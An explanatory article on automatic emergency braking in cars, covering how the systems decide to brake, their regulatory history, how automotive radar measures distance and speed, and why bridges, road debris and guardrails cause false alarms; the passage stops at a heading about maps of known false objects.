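# Automatic emergency braking: why it works best at low speed and how false alarms limit it at high speed

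## What is automatic emergency braking?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car when a collision ahead is imminent and the driver has not done enough to prevent it. Sensors at the front of the car measure the distance to the vehicle or pedestrian ahead and how fast the gap is closing. A computer uses these measurements to estimate whether the car is about to hit something and, if so, applies the brakes. Carmakers sell AEB under a confusing range of names. Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, lists sixteen, including "pre sense front" and "smart brake support".

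Automatic emergency braking exists because many drivers do not brake before they crash, and others brake too gently. In half of collisions at up to 30 km/h (19 mph), drivers do not brake at all, mainly because they are distracted, according to research that Volvo Cars cited in *City Safety standard in the new Volvo XC60* (2008).

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) distinguishes three parts of an AEB system in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the regulation that will require AEB on new American cars. Forward collision warning alerts the driver with a light, sound or vibration but does not brake the car, so a car with only this part does not have AEB. Crash imminent braking applies the brakes when the driver does not respond. Dynamic brake support adds force when the driver brakes too weakly to avoid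 the crash.

### One emergency from start to finish

Suppose a driver is looking at a phone while the car travels at 72 km/h (45 mph), or 20 metres per second, towards a line of stopped traffic. The timings below are for PRE-SAFE Brake, a Mercedes-Benz system described in *Mercedes-Benz PRE-SAFE® Brake* (2010), a notice from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Other makers choose different timings, but the order of events is much the same.

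The radar scans the road to about 200 m ahead, so the last car in the queue comes within range some ten seconds before impact. The computer then has to determine whether that car is standing in the lane or parked beside the road, where it would be no threat, as the motoring journalist Dan Mihalascu points out in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*. It does so by tracking the object from one measurement to the next and comparing its position with the predicted path of the driver's own car. In an early system, Honda (2003) predicted that path from the steering angle, wheel speed and yaw rate, which is how quickly the car is turning.

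The computer calculates the time to collision with an object in the car's path by dividing the distance to the object by the closing speed. At 100 m and 20 m/s, the time is five seconds. This calculation assumes that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. Real systems also allow for measurement errors and for the chance that the driver will brake or steer away. That chance is high with five seconds left, so the car does nothing.

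The warning comes about two and a half seconds before impact, with 50 m to go. Some cars warn the driver by touch as well as with lights and sounds. Honda's system tugged at the seat belt, and Bosch's *The automatic emergency braking protects against rear-end collisions* describes a short jerk of the brakes. When a car is closing on another too fast for the system to prevent a collision, *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts, or immediately if the system could not predict the collision that early.

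If the driver looks up and brakes, dynamic brake support controls how hard the car brakes. If the driver presses the pedal one second after the warning, 30 m from the queue, stopping in that space takes a steady deceleration of v²/2d, here 20² / (2 × 30), or about 6.7 m/s². A driver who pressed only hard enough for 4 m/s² would still be doing about 45 km/h when they reached the stopped car. The system calculates the deceleration needed to stop in time and raises the brake pressure to match, however hard the driver presses the pedal.

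If the driver does nothing, partial braking begins about one and a half seconds before impact. This slows the car somewhat and gives the driver a little more time to react. The Mercedes system also tightens the seat belts. Full braking starts only when the computer determines that a collision is unavoidable. Because it starts so late, it doesn't interrupt drivers who were about to brake or swerve in time, but an inattentive driver still crashes, though at a lower speed. Later designs brake hard early enough to stop before hitting the obstacle. When NHTSA tested cars from model years 2019 and 2020, many repeatedly avoided the vehicle ahead without any help from the driver.

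The UN regulation allows the system to stop braking if the conditions for a collision no longer exist, for instance because the vehicle ahead has driven off. In a 2008 owner's manual, Mercedes-Benz listed the events that ended the braking: the driver steered around the obstacle, the car slowed to below 15 km/h (9 mph), the sensors no longer detected the obstacle, or the system no longer calculated a risk of collision. Volvo Cars warns owners on its *City Safety* support page that the system releases the brakes after bringing the car to a standstill, and that the driver must then keep it stationary.

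The driver can also overrule the system at any point. The UN regulation requires a way to interrupt both the warning and the braking through a deliberate act, such as flooring the accelerator, steering or operating the indicator. The reasoning is that a driver who does any of these things is aware of the situation and may know something that the sensors have not detected.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

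Adaptive cruise control also brakes for the car in front, so it is easily confused with AEB. The US safety standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, defines it as a speed control that follows a lead vehicle at a preset gap by controlling the engine and brakes. Adaptive cruise control regulates speed continuously once the driver switches it on, whereas AEB is ready on every trip and acts for a second or two, if ever. The two can share equipment. Mercedes-Benz built PRE-SAFE Brake from its distance-keeping cruise control and an existing brake assistant, according to the company's *Active Brake Assist*.

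SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Under its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), adaptive cruise control is Level 1 because it provides sustained control. AEB does not count as driving automation, because a momentary intervention leaves the driver's role unchanged. A chart of the levels in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the educational coalition PAVE, lists AEB with blind spot warning among the features that offer only warnings and momentary assistance.

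AEB is a form of driver assistance. The human remains responsible for driving and is supposed to be watching the road if AEB fails to brake. An automated driving system (SAE Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving while it is engaged and needs no human supervision. SAE treats avoiding crashes as part of that system's function.

### Sensors

Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure distance and closing speed. Lidar works in roughly the same way but uses laser light. A camera is better than radar for identifying objects. Many current cars combine radar with a camera, and some rely on a camera alone.

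Radar and cameras were combined partly to detect pedestrians. Honda explains in *Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)* that its radar-only systems had difficulty detecting pedestrians, who reflect radio waves more weakly than vehicles do, so it added a camera to distinguish them from the background. In the first version of Honda Sensing, the company's driver-assistance package, the radar sits behind the grille and a single camera sits at the top of the windshield. Engineers call combining the data from both sensors sensor fusion. If the camera recognises a car and the radar confirms its distance and speed, the system has stronger evidence for braking than either sensor could provide alone.

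Each sensor also has its own weaknesses. Snow, mud or leaves on the radar unit make it less effective, and fog, snow or heavy rain can limit what a laser detects.

### Two kinds of error

An AEB system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is braking, or a decision to brake, when no collision was going to happen; drivers call it phantom braking. A missed detection is a failure to brake for a real obstacle. Carmakers acknowledge both. For example, Mercedes-Benz tells owners in the manual section *Distance warning function* that Active Brake Assist may brake "without reason" or fail to brake.

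For a given set of sensors, reducing unnecessary braking usually means missing more real hazards, and vice versa. The computer estimates the likelihood of a collision from imperfect measurements and brakes when the estimate exceeds a threshold. An echo from a metal object in the lane, for example, could come from a stopped car or a steel plate lying flat on the road. With a low threshold, the system brakes for both, while with a high one it ignores the plate and sometimes the car too. Better sensors can reduce both errors at once.

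Waiting another half second before braking also makes it clearer whether braking is needed, because the radar collects more echoes and the driver has another chance to react. But at 20 m/s, the car travels another 10 m toward whatever is in the lane during that time.

A low threshold for braking makes false alarms more likely, and needless braking can surprise the driver and create a hazard. It can also lead drivers to turn the system off. The UN regulation says that false warnings and false braking should not reach the point where they "encourage the driver to switch the system off". A driver who has done so has no protection in a real emergency, so frequent false alarms can also lead to crashes that the system might have prevented.

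### From the first radar systems to a standard feature

On 20 May 2003 Honda announced what it called the world's first Collision Mitigation Brake System, for the Inspire, a saloon sold in Japan. Its radar detected vehicles up to about 100 m ahead within a 16-degree arc. The system sounded an alarm, then braked lightly, then braked hard once a collision was unavoidable. Honda's may not have been the first such system, since CBS News reported in *New Car Warns Of Impending Crash* that Toyota had recently brought out a similar crash warning system. Mercedes-Benz added radar to its brake assistant in 2005 and autonomous partial braking a year later.

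These systems were built for higher speeds. PRE-SAFE Brake worked between 30 and 200 km/h, and Euro NCAP described it as focused on high-speed accidents rather than those typical of city driving. Volvo started with low speeds instead. Its City Safety system, announced in March 2008 as standard equipment on the XC60, used a laser sensor behind the windshield and worked only up to 30 km/h. Volvo justified this limit by its finding that 75% of reported collisions happen at or below that speed.

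According to the American version of the announcement, Volvo Cars' *City Safety system standard in the new Volvo XC60*, the computer calculated the braking force needed to avoid the vehicle ahead fifty times a second. It treated a collision as imminent when that force passed a set level and the driver had not responded. If the difference in speed was below 9 mph (about 15 km/h), the system could prevent the collision; between 9 and 19 mph, it mostly made the impact less severe. The sensor's range was much shorter than a radar's. Volvo put it at 13 feet (4 m), and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses American insurance claims, put it at 18 feet. At 30 km/h a car covers four metres in about half a second, so the system could not have worked at much higher speeds with this sensor. By February 2013 an upgraded version worked at up to 50 km/h, as Volvo Cars announced in *City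 Safety* (2013).

Carmakers agreed to make AEB standard in the United States before the law required it. On 17 March 2016, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, announced that twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the American market would make it standard on virtually all new cars by September 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans three years later. The pledge set a low standard, requiring a forward collision warning and a speed reduction of at least 10 mph in one of two track tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or 5 mph in both (IIHS, 2016). A car could therefore qualify even if it hit the target at 15 mph in the faster test. NHTSA calls the systems covered by the pledge "low-speed AEB", and objects that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and damage occur in crashes above 25 mph.

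The pledge succeeded in getting AEB into new cars. About 90% of the light vehicles built for the American market in 2022 had it. *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (IIHS, 2023) reports that by August 2023 all twenty companies had passed the agreed 95% mark for vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds, with General Motors rising from 73% to 98% in a single year. The last step, including vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, was completed in the production year that ended on 31 August 2026, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2 December 2026). Stellantis was the last of the five companies that build such vehicles for the American market to complete it. However, the heavier class never had its own target, and in 2023 General Motors met the overall target with AEB on only 6% of its heavier trucks and vans.

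Many current systems do much better than the pledge required. In 2024, IIHS replaced its test with one that runs at higher speeds and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. The federal standard, which requires crash avoidance at up to 62 mph, takes effect in 2029, but in late November 2026 NHTSA announced that it wanted to delay the standard until 2031.

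## How does a car's radar measure what is ahead?

A car's front radar measures an object's distance and direction from the car, and how fast the gap between them is closing. Most front radars transmit at about 77 GHz, where radio waves are 3.9 mm long, and use a method called frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW). The radar transmits a wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitted frequency has risen, and the difference between it and the echo's frequency gives the distance.

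The numbers below are for the earlier example of a car approaching stopped traffic at 20 m/s. The car is now 70 m from the last car in the queue and would hit it in 3.5 seconds.

### Distance

Engineers call one sweep of rising frequency a chirp. In this example the chirp covers 1 GHz in 50 microseconds (millionths of a second), so its slope, the rate at which the frequency rises, is 20 MHz per microsecond.

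The echo from the stopped car travels 140 m, there and back, at the speed of light, which takes 0.47 microseconds. Meanwhile the transmitted frequency rises by about 9.3 MHz. A circuit called a mixer combines the echo with the wave that the radar is transmitting at that moment, and produces a signal at the difference between their frequencies. This difference is the beat frequency:

beat frequency = 2RS/c

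Here R is the distance to the object, S is the slope of the chirp and c is the speed of light. Because of the mixer, the radar also does not have to sample a 77 GHz signal directly, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of radar processing. Sampling a 9 MHz signal still takes tens of millions of samples a second, but that is far fewer than a 77 GHz signal would need.

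When several objects are ahead, the mixer's output contains several beat frequencies. The computer separates them with a Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its component frequencies. Each peak in the result corresponds to a distance from which an echo came back.

Two objects at nearly the same distance produce nearly the same beat frequency, and the radar may not be able to separate them. A signal lasting 50 microseconds can separate two frequencies only if they differ by at least 20 kHz (one divided by the duration), which for this chirp corresponds to 15 cm of distance. Iovescu and Rao (2020), in *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors*, a tutorial from the chipmaker Texas Instruments, derive the general rule:

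range resolution = c/2B

B is the bandwidth, the span of frequencies the chirp covers. The formula does not include distance, so the resolution is the same at 200 m as at 10 m.

Real front radars are coarser than this. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, gives 75 cm as the typical range resolution of a front radar with a 1 GHz chirp in *Systems characteristics of automotive radars operating in the frequency band 76-81 GHz* (2018). Designers also have to trade resolution against range, because more distant objects produce higher beat frequencies. A receiver that handles frequencies up to 20 MHz could use the chirp in this example only out to 150 m. To reach further, the radar needs a chirp with a gentler slope, which means less bandwidth if the duration stays the same.

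### Closing speed

An approaching object raises the frequency of the echo slightly. This is the Doppler effect, and the size of the change is:

Doppler shift = 2v/λ

where v is the closing speed and λ is the wavelength. At 20 m/s the shift is about 10 kHz, roughly a thousandth of the beat frequency and too small to measure within one chirp. If the computer ignored it, the measured distance would be wrong by about 8 cm.

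The radar therefore sends a series of chirps and compares the phase of their echoes, meaning the point the wave has reached in its cycle. Between one chirp and the next, the car moves 1 mm closer to the queue, which is far too little to show up as a change in distance. But it shortens the round trip by 2 mm, about half a wavelength, so the phase shifts by about half a cycle.

A second Fourier transform, across the series of chirps, measures how quickly the phase is changing at each distance. The result is a range-Doppler map, a grid with distance along one side and closing speed along the other. Each cell holds the strength of the echo at that distance and speed. A longer series can distinguish smaller differences in speed. A series of 128 chirps, lasting 6.4 milliseconds, can distinguish speeds 0.3 m/s apart. That matches a production radar that Dusza, Ugarenko and colleagues (2026) tested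 in *Experimental Evaluation of Radar Sensor Mounting Height on Vehicle Active Safety Systems*.

A phase shift of slightly more than half a cycle forwards looks the same as one of slightly less than half a cycle backwards. The highest speed that the radar can measure without this ambiguity is λ/4T, where T is the time from one chirp to the next. With chirps 50 microseconds apart, this limit is 19.5 m/s. The car in the example is just over it, so the stopped traffic would appear to be moving away at 19 m/s. Shorter chirps raise the limit, to about 97 m/s at 10 microseconds, the fastest sweep in ITU's list. The computer can also compare distances over time to tell whether an object is getting closer.

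Some radars use much slower chirps, lasting 10 to 40 milliseconds. Over a 20-millisecond chirp, the beat frequency from 70 m is only 23 kHz, so a Doppler shift of 10 kHz changes it a great deal. *Advanced Signal Processing and Modeling Techniques for Automotive Radar*, a peer-reviewed survey by Biswas, Sur and colleagues (2025), describes how radars solve this by following a rising sweep with a falling one. The approaching car gives a beat of 13 kHz during the rising sweep and 34 kHz during the falling one. The average gives the distance, and half the difference gives the speed. With several objects ahead, the computer must also work out which rising beat belongs with which falling one, a problem that fast chirps avoid.

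### Direction and width

The radar measures direction with a row of receiving antennas. An echo from straight ahead reaches them at the same moment, while an echo from the left reaches the leftmost antenna first. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, an echo from 10 degrees to one side differs in phase by about a twelfth of a cycle between neighbouring antennas. A third Fourier transform, across the antennas, converts these phase differences into an angle.

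More antennas give a narrower beam. According to Zhou and colleagues, the angular resolution straight ahead is about 2/N radians, where N is the number of antennas at this spacing. A 2-degree beam therefore needs about 57 antennas. Radars can use fewer if several of them transmit. For example, eight transmitting and seven receiving antennas give 56 different signal paths, which work like a row of 56 receivers.

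The beam spreads out with distance. Its width at the object is roughly:

cross-range width = Rθ

where θ is the beam angle in radians. A 2-degree beam (0.035 radians) is 2.4 m wide at 70 m, which is wider than a car. At 12 m it is only 0.4 m wide, so the radar can pick out several points across the back of the same car. With a single object in the beam, the computer can estimate its direction more precisely than the beam width suggests, but it still cannot measure how wide the object is.

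Radar can still separate two objects in the same beam if they differ in at least one of the quantities it measures, as Biswas and colleagues note. A moving car stands out from the guardrail beside it because its closing speed is different. A stopped car and a signpost beside it both approach at the speed of the driver's own car. If they are also at the same distance, only their angles can distinguish them, and at 70 m the radar's angle measurement is often too coarse to do so.

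The radar also cannot measure sideways movement from the Doppler shift. When a pedestrian crosses the road ahead, the computer must estimate their walking speed from the change in angle between successive measurements. A person walking at 1.5 m/s takes 1.6 seconds to cross a 2-degree beam at 70 m.

### How strong the echo is

Very little of the transmitted energy comes back. A front radar with the 10 milliwatts of power and the typical antenna that the ITU lists would receive about 30 trillionths of a watt from a car 70 m away, before any losses in the equipment.

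The strength of an object's radar echo depends on its radar cross-section, which engineers express as an area. Zhou and colleagues give averages of about 10 m² for ordinary cars, 100 m² for large vehicles and 2 m² for pedestrians and bicycles. Dusza and colleagues give much lower values for pedestrians, 0.1 to 0.5 m² for adults and 0.05 to 0.2 m² for children. These figures are rough because the value changes with the object's material, shape and pose and with the angle at which the radar wave arrives.

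Radar cross-section can differ greatly from physical size. Three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the inside corner of a box, reflect a radar wave straight back to its source. The radar cross-section of such a corner is 4πa⁴/3λ², where a is the length of its edges and λ is the radar's wavelength. With 8 cm edges it is about 11 m², so a piece of metal that fits in one hand can return as strong an echo as a car.

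Distance affects the strength of the echo even more. The wave spreads out on the way to the object and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. A car at 12 m returns an echo more than a thousand times as strong as the same car at 70 m. By the same rule, a radar that can just detect a car at 200 m could detect an adult pedestrian up to about 130 m away, using Zhou's figures. If the pedestrian's radar cross-section is 0.25 m², in the middle of Dusza's range, that distance falls to about 80 m.

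The road surface also affects detection, because part of the wave bounces off it on the way to or from the object and can cancel the part that travels directly. Dusza and colleagues measured this by driving at 30 km/h towards stationary targets, with two production radars mounted at heights from 20 to 120 cm. A metal corner reflector went undetected for up to 26 m of the approach, about three seconds, when the radar was 20 to 40 cm above the road. At about 115 cm, level with the reflector, the longest gap was under 6 m. A dummy car never went undetected for more than about 5 m at any height, probably because it reflects from many points and the echoes rarely all cancel at once. The tests used a dry, empty track and only two runs per setting, so the gaps on a real road could be quite different.

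### The detection threshold

Every cell of the range-Doppler map contains some noise, much of it from the receiver itself. The computer compares each cell with a threshold to pick out those that probably also contain an echo. The choice of threshold is the radar's first trade-off between false detections and missed ones.

A fixed threshold would work badly because the background level varies. Most radars therefore use a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, which adjusts the threshold to the surroundings of each cell. In the commonest version, the computer averages the power in neighbouring cells, leaving out those immediately next to the cell in question in case the same echo has spilled into them. It then multiplies the average by a factor a and registers a detection if the cell is stronger than the result. *A Point Cloud Enhancement Method for 4D mmWave Radar Imagery* (2024) gives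 the factor as:

a = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

N is now the number of neighbouring cells in the average, and P is the chance that noise alone will exceed the threshold in any one cell. With 16 neighbours and a chance of one in a million, the factor is about 22. Even with so low a chance, a radar that produces 25 maps a second, each with 128,000 cells (1,000 distances by 128 speeds), would register about three false detections every second.

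Lowering the factor to 10 raises the chance to about four in 10,000, or more than fifty false detections in every map, but it also lets the radar detect weaker echoes. A pedestrian first detectable at 80 m with the lower threshold would be detectable only within about 66 m with the higher one. At 20 m/s, that delays detection by 0.7 seconds.

Designers tend to choose the low threshold. Zhou and colleagues report that automotive radars commonly set it at no more than ten times the background, because missing an obstacle is dangerous, and rely on later processing to remove the false detections. Later processing cannot recover an echo that the radar has already discarded.

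A strong echo can also hide a weak one. If a truck's echo falls among the neighbouring cells, it raises their average, which raises the threshold that the echo from a motorcycle beside the truck has to exceed. Biswas and colleagues describe one alternative, which sorts the neighbouring cells by strength and uses the value at a chosen position in the order, so that a few very strong cells have less effect on the threshold.

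The threshold filters out only noise, however. A metal sign returns a real, strong echo, so no threshold low enough to detect cars will reliably exclude signs.

### From detections to a tracked object

A single car can produce several detections, from its bumper, wheels and other parts. The computer groups detections that lie close together and usually discards groups with very few detections as noise. This removes many false detections, but a small or distant object may produce only one or two detections and be discarded too.

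Next, the computer tracks each group over time, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where the object will be at the next measurement, looks for a detection near that position, and corrects its estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more certain, the prediction or the measurement. For the stopped car at 70 m, with a new measurement every 40 milliseconds, the filter predicts 69.2 m, then 68.4 m, and so on. Random noise rarely produces a series of detections that fits such a path.

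Tracking also lets the system keep track of an object during a short gap in detections, such as one caused by road reflections. But both uses require choosing how long to wait. If the system waits for five consistent measurements before it accepts a new object, the car travels 4 m in the meantime. If it keeps an object for too long after the echoes stop, it may respond to something that is no longer there.

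### Darkness, weather and height

Radar sends out its own radio waves, so it works as well at night as in daylight. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) describes it as generally the most robust sensor for detecting a car's surroundings in fog and other poor visibility, although heavy rain can produce unwanted echoes at short range.

A serious weakness of conventional car radars is that they cannot usefully distinguish objects at different heights, though newer imaging radars can. The medium-range radar in Dusza's tests covered about 5 degrees above and below the horizontal, a band about 12 m high at 70 m ahead. The radar measures the distance, speed and sideways angle of anything it detects in that band, whether the road surface or a bridge, but not its height.

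Radar is also poor at identifying what it has detected. The strength of the echo is a weak clue because it varies so much, and at 70 m the beam is too wide to show an object's shape. Movement helps, since something travelling along the lane at 15 m/s is almost certainly a vehicle, but a stopped car doesn't provide that clue.

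## Why do harmless objects look like obstacles to a radar?

A stopped car, a bridge and a drain cover all approach at the speed of the driver's own car, so a radar cannot use closing speed to identify which is an obstacle. Engineers call echoes from things that do not matter for driving "clutter".

Strictly speaking, the closing speed of a stationary object also depends on its direction. Moon, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Ego-Vehicle Speed Correction for Automotive Radar Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the relationship as:

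closing speed = V cos θ

V is the speed of the driver's car and θ is the angle between its direction of travel and the object. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 70 m from a line of stopped traffic. At that distance, the closing speed is 19.97 m/s for a signpost 4 m to one side and 19.96 m/s for a bridge 4.5 m above the radar. For a drain cover in the lane, it is about half a millimetre per second below 20 m/s. The radar in the example can distinguish speeds only if they differ by at least 0.3 m/s, so it cannot use closing speed to tell any of these objects from the stopped traffic.

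The differences grow as the car gets closer, but too late to be much use. The signpost's closing speed does not differ by 0.3 m/s until the car is about 23 m away, and stopping in that distance would take nearly all the grip tyres have on a dry road. Moon and colleagues measured the same effect while driving between guardrails at 17.5 m/s. The closing speed of the nearest parts of the rails varied with their angle, but the closing speed of parts more than about 60 m away was almost equal to the car's own speed.

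### Metal on the road

A steel plate lying on the road reflects most of the radar wave forwards, away from the car, but its edges can send some of it back. A conventional radar does not measure height, so it cannot distinguish the flat plate from a taller obstacle. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), a review of what misleads car radars, also lists manhole covers and drinks cans among the low objects that can affect them. Very small objects, such as screws, reflect too little energy to cause a problem.

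A dish-shaped metal surface makes an object appear many times its real size to a radar, according to Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (September 2016). A discarded can with its hollow base towards the car may therefore look like a large obstacle. Wood and painted plastic, by contrast, are almost transparent to radar. Tesla was announcing software that would let its cars brake on radar evidence without confirmation from the camera, and it called avoiding false alarms "the big problem in using radar to stop the car".

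Getting closer to an object on the road doesn't make it much easier to tell by radar that the object is harmless. If the radar is 50 cm above the ground and its beam extends 5 degrees below the horizontal, a plate lying on the road stays in the beam until it is less than 6 m away.

### Bridges and overhead signs

A bridge on a flat road is easier to rule out because it leaves the radar beam as the car approaches. With the same radar and a beam that extends 5 degrees upwards, a bridge with 5 m of clearance leaves the beam when the car is about 51 m away. A stopped car would still be in the beam at that distance. At 20 m/s, the system then has about two and a half seconds before a collision.

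Slopes make it much harder to tell whether a car will pass under an object. If a road drops 4 m to pass under a bridge with 5 m of clearance, the underside of the bridge is only 1 m above the road where the car is approaching, so the bridge is straight ahead until the car starts to descend. A sign just beyond the top of a hill causes a similar problem, because a climbing car points up towards it. Tesla found that satellite navigation did not give height accurately enough to tell whether the car would pass underneath, and that by the time the slope changed it was too late to brake.

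Scholtes and Eckstein cite drives recorded by comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, in which a car's emergency braking acted ten times when the driver did not. Overhead structures triggered two of these activations. A metal plate and a plastic container on the road also caused needless braking.

### Guardrails and parked cars on bends

On a bend, whatever is straight ahead of the car is usually outside its lane. If the bend has radius r, the lane at distance d is about d²/2r to one side. With a radius of 300 m and a distance of 70 m, that is about 8 m, so the object straight ahead may be a guardrail or a parked car.

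The computer predicts the car's path from the steering angle and yaw rate, which describe only the bend the car is already in. As the car approaches a bend, the predicted path runs straight into the guardrail until the driver starts to turn. Once the car is turning, small errors also matter. At 20 m/s, an error of half a degree per second in the yaw rate moves the predicted path by about a metre at 70 m, which can be enough to make a parked car appear to be in the lane.

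Guardrail posts also reflect radar strongly. As the car passes them, the computer can mistake the series of echoes for a single object travelling alongside at the same speed.

### Echoes that take a longer route

A radar wave can bounce off the car ahead, then off a guardrail or tunnel wall, before it returns to the radar. Engineers call this multipath propagation. The echo travels further than a direct one and arrives from the direction of the guardrail or wall, so the computer registers a second car, or "ghost", where there is nothing. Long structures such as guardrails can keep producing a ghost from one measurement to the next, which makes it hard to remove.

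A wave can also bounce back and forth between the car ahead and the radar's own car. It then makes the round trip twice, so a vehicle 20 m away produces a ghost, or false detection, at 40 m. In *Noise Filtering in Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems with Sensor Fusions*, Hsu, Li and Chang (2015) remove such ghosts by looking for an object at twice the distance of another. Two real vehicles could also be spaced like this, but a ghost has double the closing speed of the nearer vehicle as well, which helps to distinguish it from a real one.

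Multipath is sometimes useful because a wave that passes under the vehicle ahead can reveal another vehicle in front of it that the driver cannot see. Tesla planned to use such echoes for braking.

Other vehicles' radars can also interfere. Scholtes and Eckstein cite earlier work concluding that interference would probably not create false objects but could make a radar less sensitive and so cause it to miss objects. They expect the problem to grow as more cars carry several radars.

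### Ignoring objects that have never moved

The oldest way to deal with stationary clutter is to ignore any object that the radar has never detected moving. Ars Technica's *Why emergency braking systems sometimes hit parked cars and lane dividers* (2018) traces this approach to the first adaptive cruise control systems, about twenty years earlier. Their radars could not tell the few stationary objects on the road from the many beside or above it. The designers intended the systems for motorways, where almost all stationary objects are outside the car's path, and relied on the driver to avoid the others.

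Radar detects stationary objects well, but the software often discards them. A car that brakes to a halt while the radar is tracking it is an exception, because its earlier movement shows that it is a vehicle.

*Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) shows why designers were so cautious. The study followed 150 American trucks for a year, each with one of two brands of crash-avoidance system that could alert the driver to stationary objects. The researchers checked 454 of these alerts against video and judged 442 (97%) to be false, because the radar was tracking something irrelevant or something in another lane. Overhead objects and objects on bends were common causes. None of the 454 alerts came before a crash or a near miss. Drivers received fewer than 2.5 such alerts in 11 hours on average, but even that rate would have been intolerable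 if the trucks had braked hard each time.

Because of this filter, the system may not brake for a vehicle that was already stationary when the radar first detected it. If the radar has a range of 200 m and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the radar has at most ten seconds to detect the vehicle moving. It has much less time if a truck hides the stopped vehicle and then changes lanes. Cars with driver assistance have crashed into stopped vehicles, including fire engines, that their systems were not designed to brake for.

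The filter also needs an accurate measurement of the car's own speed. The car calculates this from the rotation of its wheels, so worn or underinflated tyres cause errors. Moon and colleagues found that wheel speed and satellite measurements differed by 1.8% in their test car. At 20 m/s that is 0.36 m/s, enough to make a signpost appear to move slowly along the road.

### Confirmation by camera

Many systems brake for a stationary object only if the camera confirms that it is a vehicle. In a 2021 bulletin on its Wingman Fusion system for trucks, Bendix, an American brake manufacturer, tells operators that without this confirmation the system can only issue an alert. The camera may fail to confirm a vehicle because of the vehicle's angle, shape, size or position in the lane, or because the vehicle comes into view too late. Poor light and low contrast also limit braking.

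Bendix acknowledges that signs and bridges can still occasionally cause false alerts or momentary braking. It thinks this generation of technology is unlikely to eliminate these events completely.

*Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes a small experiment on a golf cart fitted with a production radar, a camera and a motor that pulled the brake pedal. When the radar detected something, the computer counted the pixels in the matching part of the camera image that lay on an edge, such as the outline of a person. It treated the object as real if the count reached a threshold. A higher threshold reduced false alarms but made the system miss more real objects.

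One of the researchers labelled 317 of these image patches by hand, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. With a threshold of 2.5% edge pixels, the check missed one obstacle but wrongly confirmed an obstacle in 80 of the empty patches. Raising the threshold to 8% cut the false confirmations to 24, but the check then missed 29 obstacles, or 18% of them. Street lights and reflective surfaces made the check less reliable in the evening, when only 27% of confirmations at the 2.5% threshold were correct.

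The researchers used the lower threshold in their driving tests, most of them at 20 to 30 km/h. The cart braked in all 33 tests with a real threat, but also in all three tests where an object stood near its path but not in it. The camera had correctly confirmed that there was an object, but this did not show whether the cart would hit it. Three tests are too few to estimate how often such unnecessary braking would happen on the road, and production systems use far more capable image recognition.

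A camera can also help by providing a distance to compare with the radar's. Hsu and colleagues treat an object as metal on the road if the radar measures it as closer than the vehicle in the camera image by more than a set amount. The risk is that a real obstacle in front of a vehicle could meet the same condition. The researchers tested their filters only at speeds of 10 to 50 km/h and distances of 5 to 50 m.

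### Waiting for several measurements

Waiting for repeated detections can remove some ghosts as well as random noise. Akula and colleagues required detections in three consecutive radar updates and found that this removed most ghosts. Tesla's 2016 system compared radar snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart with the car's speed and expected path. Hsu and colleagues discard an object if its measured positions over time scatter widely around the predicted ones.

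Requiring several detections in a row causes the longest delay for objects with weak or unsteady echoes. Suppose that measurements are independent and that noise exceeds the detection threshold at a given spot in 1% of them. The chance of noise doing so three times in a row is one in a million. If the radar requires three detections in a row, it confirms a car that it detects every time after three measurements. A pedestrian whom it detects only half the time takes 14 on average. At ten measurements a second, that is 1.4 seconds, during which the radar's own car, moving at 20 m/s, travels 28 m.

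Waiting does nothing to filter out a bridge or a steel plate, because both return real echoes every time.

### Height from the pattern of echoes

The computer can estimate an object's height from the way its echo strengthens and weakens during the approach. As the car gets closer, the wave that bounces off the road alternately reinforces and cancels the direct one. Between distances d₁ and d₂, the number of these cycles is approximately:

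cycles = (2hH/λ)(1/d₂ − 1/d₁)

Here h is the height of the radar, H is the height of the object and λ is the wavelength. For a radar 50 cm above the road, the echo from a bridge 5 m high goes through about five and a half cycles as the car moves from 100 m to 70 m away, compared with only about half a cycle for a bumper 50 cm high.

*Radar-interference-based bridge identification for collision avoidance systems* (2011) applied this method to measurements from a real scanning radar and found it usable in traffic. *FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections* (2023) tested height estimation with a metal corner reflector at heights from 0 to 2.5 m. It used a Fourier transform to find how rapidly the echo strength varied, and concluded that the method was suitable for vehicles.

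However, a corner reflector is an ideal target because its echo comes from a single point. Cars and bridges reflect from many points at different heights, so their patterns overlap. The top edge of a stopped truck, 4 m above the road, would produce more than four cycles over the same 30 m, and a system that relied on that echo could mistake the truck for a bridge. The method also takes time, because a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 1.5 seconds to cover those 30 m.

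### A map of known false objects

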